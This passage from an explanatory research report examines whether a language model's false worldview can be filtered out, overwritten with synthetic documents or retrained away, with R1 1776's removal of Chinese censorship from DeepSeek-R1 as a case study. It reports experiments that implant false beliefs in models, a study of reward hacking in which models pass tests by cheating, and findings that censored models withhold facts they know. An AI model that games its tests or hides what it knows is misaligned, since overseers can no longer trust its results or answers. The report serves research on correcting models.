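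Something similar may have happened by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that this distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker than leading US models at exploiting software flaws. If the accusation is true and those outputs showed little of Fable's hacking skill, neither of which is established, then K3 learned the abilities the outputs showed but not that skill.

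Distillation can make a removal last but can't complete it, so the unlearning has to be good before distillation starts. A student learns whatever outlook its teacher still expresses. Suppose the treated council model never mentions the council but still assumes, in answers about banks and vaccine trials, that official denials are lies. The student would pick up that assumption from thousands of ordinary answers and hold it as firmly as anything else it learned. It would also inherit any collateral damage, since it can't learn what the teacher no longer shows.

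### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer training a new model can leave out the unwanted texts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with texts on biology that could help someone make weapons. They used a language model to list technical terms, then flagged every document containing at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder filter, used for the last stage of training, had a second program check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

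Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text on a target subject. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it. That was more than ten times as much training as models had resisted with the best methods applied after training.

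They also trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text. This did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text. So a developer can accidentally undo a removal by training the model on unrelated data.

Filtering has limits even for a technical subject. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the model's input, the filtered models easily used it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both further training and a supplied passage. Their models were also weaker than others of the same size. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are an imperfect measure because models can sometimes guess the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores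 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without reading the question.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. Breaking into a computer system takes much the same skills as writing and repairing software, and a company that sells a coding assistant can't filter those out. A good programmer can work out many attacks without having read about them.

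### Can anyone filter out an outlook?

Filtering probably works best on knowledge that a model can get only from a small, recognisable group of documents. O'Brien and colleagues propose much the same rule to explain why filtering out toxic text works less well than filtering out biology. Two earlier groups had found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can block precise knowledge but not general tendencies, among which they count "aligning with a particular set of principles". This is a guess that fits a few studies, but if it is right, filtering would not block a worldview.

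The practical difficulties support the same conclusion. A word list worked for virology because the field has its own vocabulary, but the council articles share most of their words with ordinary reporting. A language model could judge the outlook of every document instead, but O'Brien and colleagues used a word list so that they could skip a careful reading of more than 90% of their documents. The model's own outlook would also affect its judgments.

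A filter for a worldview would have to be far more accurate, too. If only 50 documents describe a laboratory technique, a filter that catches 99% of them will probably leave one or none. If 10 million documents take a government's position for granted, the same filter would leave 100,000, ten times as many as the LessWrong writer used to teach a model that honey spoils quickly. The remaining documents would be much more diluted among other texts, but would also support one another.

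Even a perfect filter might not produce the model the owner wants. A model that was never trained on the council theory doesn't believe it, but also hasn't learned to reject it. Filtered models readily use information in their input, so a user who pastes in a persuasive council article might convince the model for the length of the conversation. The groups that filtered out toxic text similarly speculated that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to resist it. A better training set would probably keep the council articles and add good explanations of what is wrong with them.

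Filtering may also give less lasting protection against a worldview than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of training is not much for a determined attacker, and they place more hope in the difficulty of getting good training texts. The dangerous-knowledge tests and texts they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. But someone who wants to put a conspiracy theory or a government's line back into a model can use texts that its supporters publish for free.

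## Can a false worldview be overwritten instead of erased?

People who want to correct a conspiracy theory can train a model on their own texts, just as believers can. Instead of trying to delete the theory, the owner of the council model could train the model on thousands of texts about a world in which publishers appoint editors and no council exists. Researchers call this method synthetic document fine-tuning. They have mostly used it to implant false beliefs, often to study how a model acts when it is mistaken about its situation, but those experiments are still the best evidence on what it takes to change a model's beliefs.

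### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The developer first writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the new claim is true, including the claim's background, the reasons for it and its consequences. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the developer would have to specify whether a year on Earth was still the same length. Hase and colleagues noted that editing in a new fact leaves many other questions open, and the description addresses part of this problem.

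A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with particular documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), for example, one model proposed 18 kinds of document for each claim. Another wrote the documents in six styles and three lengths, with four ways of handling the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. A last editing pass removed hedges and any allusion to the true fact.

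Training works as it does in pretraining, with one change. Each document begins with a short tag, and the program ignores its errors in predicting the tag itself. For a document with the words *w*₁ to *wₙ*, it minimises

−Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | tag, *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁), with the sum running from *t* = 1 to *n*.

When every training text is about one subject, the model starts to bring that subject up in unrelated conversations. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model with an implanted belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug to someone who had asked about careers in health policy. The tag limits this side effect because the model can learn to raise the subject mainly after the tag, while still learning the claim. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training texts also helps.

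### How deep the implanted beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate, and 40,000 web pages. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
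- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

They compared document training with two alternatives, a system prompt and AlphaEdit. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, was the best of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. AlphaEdit is the editing method that shields a list of protected facts. They gave all three the first section's tests of generality, robustness and internal resemblance to real knowledge.

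AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Part of the difficulty was translating a story into edits, because AlphaEdit needs short statements that link a subject to an object. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022" and "Kansas abortion" fixes that, but the activation AlphaEdit uses as its key then also encodes the extra words. Generating more rewordings of each statement did not reliably help. A worldview is much more like a story than a list of capitals, so these results are strong evidence against using located edits to replace one.

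Prompting looked much better on some tests. Prompted models used the false claim when writing code and estimating quantities several steps removed from it. But many stopped asserting it when a second model produced arguments against it, or when told to answer from first principles.

Models trained on documents mostly kept their new beliefs under the same pressure, and some tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It began on one side and ended on the other in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that models may not have learned to use reasoning time to question their beliefs, in which case better training could change this result. Larger models were no harder to convince than smaller ones.

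The method was least reliable for the egregious claims. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

Slocum and colleagues also found limits in a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a truth probe on these claims and on ordinary facts. They tested the probe on a claim left out of its training. It detected none of the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended, and missed three of the five about earlier events. But it usually detected the less plausible falsehoods.

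### What a replacement has to contain

For anyone planning a removal, the most useful experiments varied the documents. Slocum and colleagues began with documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the world and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or more direct in supporting it, strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making them more realistic had a much smaller effect. Replacing invented experts with famous ones made no clear difference, so who was speaking doesn't seem to have mattered.

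Reducing the variety of the documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much less likely to use the claim in tasks and reasoning where the claim was only indirectly relevant. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and reduced the number of distinct prompts that generated them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the description.

Suppose the owner of the council model trains it on 40,000 ways of saying that the council does not exist. The model will probably deny the council when asked, but may still explain a bank failure as if the council existed. The replacement worldview has to explain what the theory explained. That requires a consistent set of documents on how publishers choose editors, why newspapers dismiss reporters, how a real press scandal came to light and what an honest denial looks like. The documents should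 also cover banks and vaccine trials if the theory has affected the model's answers about them.

The owner has an advantage over Slocum and colleagues because a true account doesn't have to be made up. Real newspapers, court records and company accounts are already consistent with each other, and the model has learned something about them from the rest of its training. Training that implants a falsehood has to overcome all of that.

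But the truth may be implausible to this particular model. Across the 24 claims, the probability the model gave a claim before training predicted well how firmly the claim took hold, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures. To a model that has believed in the council throughout, "the editor is telling the truth" may be closer in plausibility to the inverse cube law than to a golf result. Egregious claims did take hold better with more documents, and with more unique ones. For one such claim, cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief on open questions from 80% to 50%. So replacing a deeply entrenched outlook probably takes a larger and more varied set of documents. Slocum and colleagues implanted only isolated facts, and they list connected belief systems and values among the things they did not test.

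### Does the old belief survive underneath?

A model that firmly believes a new account may still have the old one in its weights. Deeb and Roger tested training on wrong answers as one of their removal methods, and most of the original facts from pretraining came back under the retraining test described in the previous section. They used short answers rather than rich documents, so the result may not fully apply to overwriting with rich documents.

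Sutradhar and Roger give another reason for doubt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each time stating the fact in a special tag in the prompt. They wanted a single model to believe whatever the tag contained, including facts it had never trained on. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's activations into words, counted terms such as "false" and "wrong", and found no more sign of disbelief than for true facts.

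But with a suitable training rate, the false belief stayed at its original level whenever the tag was absent. The same weights supported both accounts, and a line in the prompt determined which one the model acted on. Beliefs trained this way held up less well under pushback than those from ordinary document training. Still, the experiment shows that a new belief can look genuine, even in the model's internals, while the old one remains intact. By the criteria in this report's first section, this kind of overwriting is suppression.

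In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a new belief survives further training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in general, as a later section explains. Earlier work had found that telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand could do the same.

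They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed the tests of belief by speaking well of hacking, keeping that view in debate and approving of its own hacked answers. Then they rewarded it for passing faulty tests on 103 programming problems, which it could do only by cheating. On a combined score for misconduct from 0 to 1, the four training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36, so the implanted belief had made the misconduct worse, while the simple instruction still worked.

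For comparison, Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. Models trained on these documents did take on those views when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add a new association but does not easily break an old one, in this case the link between cheating and being bad. They suspect the documents even strengthened that link.

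This is one association in one model, and Jose and Stastny limit their claim to the scales they tried. But replacing a worldview largely means breaking old associations, such as the one between an official denial and guilt. A corpus that names the council on every page to refute it might preserve that link. The editing pass in Sutradhar and Roger's recipe, which deletes every mention of the rival account, would avoid this, but it would give the model no practice in explaining what is wrong with the theory, which a repaired model should be able to do. Mixing the two kinds of document seems sensible, though none of these experiments shows the right proportions.

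### Is correction as easy as implantation?

The council case is closer to correcting a misled model than to misleading a well-informed one. Researchers could test this kind of correction by implanting a false belief in a model and then training it away.

Slocum and colleagues used a technique called LoRA, which leaves Llama's original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices that are added to them. Removing those matrices trivially removes the belief, because it restores the original model exactly. A worldview learned in pretraining has no such detachable part, so a useful test has to correct the belief by further training.

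Le-Cascarino ran a test of this kind in *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a project for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The first phase implanted beliefs through documents and the second tried to reverse them, with 34 questions to track the changes. The insertion was targeted, but the reversal was not. If that holds generally, it is bad news for the owner of the council model, who needs the reversal to be precise. One small project with 34 questions can't settle the matter, and the test deserves a proper replication on a large model.

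Located edits may be easier to take back selectively. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) starts from the fact that any matrix *W* is a sum of simple terms,

*W* = Σ σ*ᵢ uᵢ vᵢ*ᵀ,

where *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are directions and σ*ᵢ* is the strength of each term. The method assumes that each edit shows up in only a few of the strongest terms, so that weakening the right ones undoes a chosen edit. In tests it reversed selected edits and largely kept the others. On Llama 3 8B, after edits with MEMIT, performance on six general tasks stayed close to that of the edited model. The approach depends on the edits remaining separable, which the researchers expect only when there is a moderate number of them. It also undoes changes that an editor made to a matrix, and most worldviews did not get into a model that way.

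Implanted beliefs may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that document training biases a model's activations towards the implanted subject. Slocum and colleagues saw the same bias on unrelated web text. Using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text made the trace fainter but also affected the belief score. A worldview absorbed gradually from millions of pages should leave no such obvious trace, so it may be harder to reverse than a newly implanted one.

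### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

A good replacement should change the beliefs that depended on the old account and leave the others alone. *What happens when you train models on false facts* measured this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The three implanted claims were that cake batter needs frozen butter, that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of calculations depend on where you are. The paper tested each claim with 20 statements that it would make more likely, 20 negations of these and 20 unrelated statements. For example, the discovery of a planet would make schools more likely to update their science lessons. A truth probe gave each statement a probability before and after training.

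| Claim and model size | Claim itself: before | Change | Consequences: before | Change | Change in negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen butter, 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.48 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Frozen butter, 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Local arithmetic, 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.64 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
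| Local arithmetic, 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | 0.44 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The smaller model extended the new belief to its consequences, but it also changed its view of unrelated statements. The larger model left unrelated statements mostly alone, but in two of the three cases it did not extend the new belief to its consequences. In the butter case, the claim's score rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the scores of the statements it should have supported fell by 0.02. If larger models generally behave like this, a developer can't rely on correcting the council's existence to correct the rest of the theory, and the documents would have to correct each part.

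The probe is imprecise, though. Before any training, it gave a probability of 0.94 to the invented planet and 0.68 to the idea that arithmetic varies from place to place. The writer also reports that statements with extreme probabilities moved most, and takes this to mean that confidence does not make a belief stable. Part of this pattern comes from the limits of the scale, since a statement at 0.95 has little room to rise. But the unrelated statements showed no such pattern, so those limits don't explain all of it.

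A change of subject may explain much of the general blurring of true and false mentioned in the first section. In the 8B model, the average probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements were initially 0.88 apart. Training on the three false claims shrank this gap by 0.15 on average. Training on dialogues about booking flights or on ordinary helpful conversations barely changed it, which the writer takes as a sign that falsehoods cause the blurring. But training on maths problems shrank the gap by 0.13, so a corpus of true documents about newspapers might also cause some of the blurring.

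Sutradhar and Roger found a related loss. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and asked the copies whether various things were real or fictional. The list included 24 real entities and two kinds of fictional ones, well-known inventions such as Hogwarts and new ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The copies were worse than the original model at telling real from fictional, though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had not changed. True documents might well do less harm here, since they don't train the model to treat things that never existed as real.

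*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift faded as questions moved further from the training material, but it still affected a task that measured gender bias.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

If the new account fails to take hold, the developer may end up with a model that outputs it but believes something else. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) that this can itself be dangerous. They had a model write wrong answers to questions on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them several times, making them worse each time. For "Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower?", the mildest error was Madrid, and the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned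 Qwen3.6-27B separately on each.

None of this material was harmful. But after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or deceptive attitudes. After training on the worst errors, more than 60% were. The other subjects showed the same trend, and general ability hardly changed. The trained models gave wrong answers when they answered in their own words, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true option a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misaligned answers.

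Nonsensical answers differ from mild errors in more than how strongly the model disbelieves them, so this part of the study can't isolate the cause. The second part is closer to the council case. The researchers took 12 recent events on which the model strongly favoured the true outcome and built three sets of training answers for each. The first set gave the true outcome. For the second, they told a model to assert a false outcome without ever admitting it was false. For the third, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

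They then measured how far the old belief had survived, using a truth probe:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated material. A value near zero or below means that the falsehood had taken the truth's place. In the models trained on instructed falsehoods, surviving belief and misalignment rose together, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions. The answers from a coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, although both sets asserted the same falsehood.

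Screening the training data would have missed almost all of the false answers. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of them, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%. The same two tools caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that looks for traits such as dishonesty in a model's activations did react to the falsehoods, but it could not predict which of the two versions would do more harm.

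Correcting a model that sincerely believes something false may carry the same risk. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't tell a false update from one that merely contradicts what it knows. On that view, if the council model's owner trains it on thousands of short answers denying the council, and it still believes in the council, it is learning to say what it takes to be false. It might then generalise to other kinds of dishonesty.

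Their data can't confirm this, because every statement that contradicted the model's beliefs was also false. A true correction may replace the old belief more completely, because it fits better with the many accurate beliefs the council model presumably has about newspapers, companies and courts. But an entrenched theory includes explanations for contrary evidence, so it may survive a correction that would replace a belief about one recent event.

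To answer the question, researchers would implant the council theory in a model with a rich set of documents until it passed the depth tests. They would correct one copy with short denials and another with documents about the real press, then measure how much of the belief remained in each and how often each misbehaved. As a control, a third copy that had never believed the theory would get the same corrections. If only the copies that had believed the theory began to misbehave, the cause would be disbelief rather than falsehood.

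Until someone runs that experiment, the framing result suggests that rich documents would work better than bare denials. This is an extrapolation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, not synthetic documents. Documents can also do harm: in Jose and Stastny's study, they raised misconduct on one of the three tests before the model had learned to cheat. The owner also could not rely on a truth probe alone to confirm that the correction had worked. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, such probes classified many claims as true when a model had only read them in its prompt, and the model gave up those beliefs in debate.

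## What happened when developers removed a government's line from a model?

The experiments so far dealt with facts and beliefs that researchers chose for convenience. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had something closer to a real outlook because its answers on Chinese politics followed the government's official line. Anyone can download and retrain its weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, which it said was free of that line. Outside researchers then examined both models and reported less favorable results than Perplexity had.

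### How DeepSeek-R1 answered before retraining

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, leaving out any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 recited a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. Either way, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

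R1's censorship depended on the language and type of request. It censored almost all of the questions in Chinese translation, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, they saw no censorship. Summarising a text doesn't require judging whether it is true, so that result alone is weak evidence about the model's outlook. But an outlook should not depend this much on the language of the question, and the pattern looks more like a habit tied to direct questions.

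### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that China censors, then built a classifier to recognise questions about them in many languages. According to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, it ran the classifier over its users' questions, kept only those from users who had agreed to their use in training, and dropped any with personal information, which left 40,000. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the team paired each question with a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Finding good answers was one of the hardest parts, and Perplexity did not disclose its sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

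Perplexity's documentation for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human and AI judges checked for answers that evaded the question or sanitised the subject, and rated about 85% of the original model's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's. On three of four public tests of language and mathematics, the two models scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. On the fourth, a competition for high-school students, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem on a 30-problem exam. Perplexity concluded that the retraining had not affected the model's core reasoning.

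### What those tests could not detect

The judges looked for evasion rather than factual errors. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with answers from the original R1, which they had made to reason first. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 63%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false. GPT-4.1 and o3 only had to pick the better of two answers, so these percentages don't show how many errors R1 1776 or the original made. They do suggest that Perplexity's retraining made the model more forthcoming without making it more reliable.

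The public tests also had a gap, because all four are in English. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, which compares the company's own retrained version of R1 with R1 1776, reports a "significant regression" in R1 1776's score on mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, but the finding is plausible, since changing how a model answers questions about China could easily disturb its other work in Chinese. The damage also seems to have been avoidable, because Microsoft's model answered as many of the blocked questions as R1 1776 and performed about as well as the original R1 on general tests. Microsoft had trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported bias and 110,000 on safety.

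Neither company reported checking whether the official line also shaped answers on uncensored subjects, such as economic history or labour law. If it did, a test built from a list of censored topics would have missed it.

### The refusals that came back

A fixed list of questions detects only the censorship its makers expect. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built an automated audit that prompts a model to list subjects it avoids, checks whether the model refuses requests about them, and uses the confirmed subjects to find more. They applied it to a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, at full precision and compressed to 8 bits per weight.

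The compressed model refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the full-precision model refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the student-led protests, but the compressed model apologised and said it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed version, which censored much more than the version Perplexity had evaluated. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues put all their questions to R1 1776 through the same service and found no censored answers, which is consistent with the audit if they ran their tests after the fix.

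Rounding the weights can undo unlearning, but it had little effect at 8 bits in the earlier experiments, and Rager and colleagues did not establish the mechanism in their audit. Findings also differ on how much the model censored before retraining. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight version of R1 refused a wide range of Chinese political topics, while Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their 10,030 questions. The audit counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of six requests or declined to write the requests, which may explain part of the difference. The audit therefore clearly shows that a compressed model can behave differently from the one its developer tested, but it is weaker evidence of how much censorship the retraining had removed.

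The audit also looked mainly for refusals, but most of R1's censorship consisted of reciting the government's line. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined models' descriptions of photographs from events such as the Tiananmen protests. It sorted the state-aligned answers into open endorsement, euphemism and deflection, none of which requires a refusal.

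### Hiding the truth or believing the official account?

If a model has learned the truth but withholds it, a developer only has to remove the censorship. A model that believes the official account reasons and acts on it even when nothing triggers the censorship, so the developer has to change that belief.

R1 itself mostly seems to withhold facts. When Naseh and colleagues got it to reason before answering, it fully answered 97.86% of the questions it had censored.

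*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. The researchers studied two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and chose 90 test questions from among those Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately. They used GPT-4.1-mini's answers to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain, and checked them with Google's Gemini. The Qwen models sometimes answered the same question falsely and sometimes correctly.

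The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, such as an assistant admitting that it had just deceived someone. This training raised the share of facts the smaller model gave across ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. The examples contained none of those facts, so the model must already have had them. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful conversations also made answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the effects of the censorship training rather than from the honesty examples.

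Casademunt and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on larger models because of their size. But two methods that leave the weights unchanged also substantially raised the honesty scores of DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all been below 30 out of 100. One of these methods shows the model examples of truthful answers first. No method completely stopped any model from giving false answers.

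The models may know what foreigners say about Tiananmen without believing it. One of the successful methods had the model continue a transcript featuring an "unbiased AI", so the model may have been playing that character, much as Llama played someone who thinks honey spoils. Another result is harder to explain this way. The researchers showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini at this, and could tell that the official account was false.

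The evidence is less clear for some claims. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested whether a model with 8 billion weights gives a true sentence a higher probability than three false ones. The model strongly favoured the true sentence that the government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989, with a margin of +17.96. But it gave at least one false alternative a higher probability than the true sentence that China now censors discussion of the massacre, with a margin of −17.56. One of those alternatives was that Chinese schools discuss the events openly. The model may have a false belief about present-day China, or suppression may affect even the probabilities it gives to plain sentences.

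R1's reasoning about Taiwan is similarly mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 on ten questions in Chinese and English, and it failed every question in both languages. In its reasoning, R1 wrote that it "must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which reads like a rule about what to tell the user. But it also wrote, as fact, that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

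So on well-documented events, these models mostly suppress accurate information they have learned. The studies provide much less evidence about evaluations, such as whether one-party rule has been good for China, where a model might give the official view without suppressing another. Making R1 1776 therefore mainly meant lifting suppression, which is easier than removing a worldview. The suppression may also have been fairly shallow. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting 7-billion-weight model censored 95.5% of new questions on the subject, with little change in its mathematics and science scores. Perplexity could draw on an accurate account already in R1, but the owner of the council model may have none to draw on, because that model treats the council as real in every kind of task.

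### Shifting a partisan leaning

A partisan leaning consists largely of value judgments, so it is a better test of whether training can change an outlook. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on partisan conversations affected even a later task. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment did not, and it changed the models' attitudes only on closely related questions. If this holds generally, documents that correct an outlook's factual claims may not remove its influence on the model's behavior.

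Training a model on one subject can also change its views on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers to economic questions. The answers were factually defensible and passed a moderation filter. The models then shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while their general abilities stayed intact. Some outputs went far beyond anything in the training data, including endorsements of political violence. Perplexity's 40,000 answers about China could similarly have changed its model's views on other political subjects, and the company's published tests would not have shown it.

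Steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes, avoids retraining. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. With ω for that direction, scaled to length 1, removing the partisan part of an activation *h* gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · ω) ω.

Removing the direction had uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral description of his office. But it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", a conservative view, and its completion on repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam calls the method "not a guarantee of neutrality" and suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, that later layers may restore it, or that a general lean may be spread throughout the weights.

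Pushing the model towards one party had worse side effects. The model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and doctors whose politics roughly fitted the position. It recommended living in Austin and Portland when pushed to the left, and in Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed to the right, though its advice on cars did not change. The model also made up a newspaper byline when the direction was removed, but Tam's examples don't include the unmodified model's completions, so the removal may not have caused this. She also doesn't say how often any of these effects occurred across her 150 prompts.

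Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, steered two 7-billion-weight models towards zero on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. To treat languages alike, they first aligned the activations for each one with those for English. They then subtracted a steering direction *v* with a strength that depends on the model's uncertainty *u*, from 0 to 1:

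*h*′ = *h* − γ(1 − *u*) *v*,

where γ is the maximum strength. Confident answers therefore get the largest correction. Most languages ended up near zero, with little loss of quality. But the quality score measured length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so a fluent invented quotation of the kind Tam found would not have lowered it. Steering also leaves the weights as they were, so it only suppresses the leaning.

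### What counts as neutral?

Zero on the Political Compass and the midpoint between two American parties are both targets that someone has to choose. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that aligning every language with English may introduce an English-speaking bias. The choice of target is even more contentious when developers are removing a government's line.

Perplexity argues that its target is simply the truth. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and an answer halfway between that and the official account would be less accurate without being more neutral. Sherwood News quoted examples from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, of questions that R1 1776 could now answer, including who Xi Jinping is and how Taiwan's independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. Users have good reason to want direct answers to these questions, whatever their politics.

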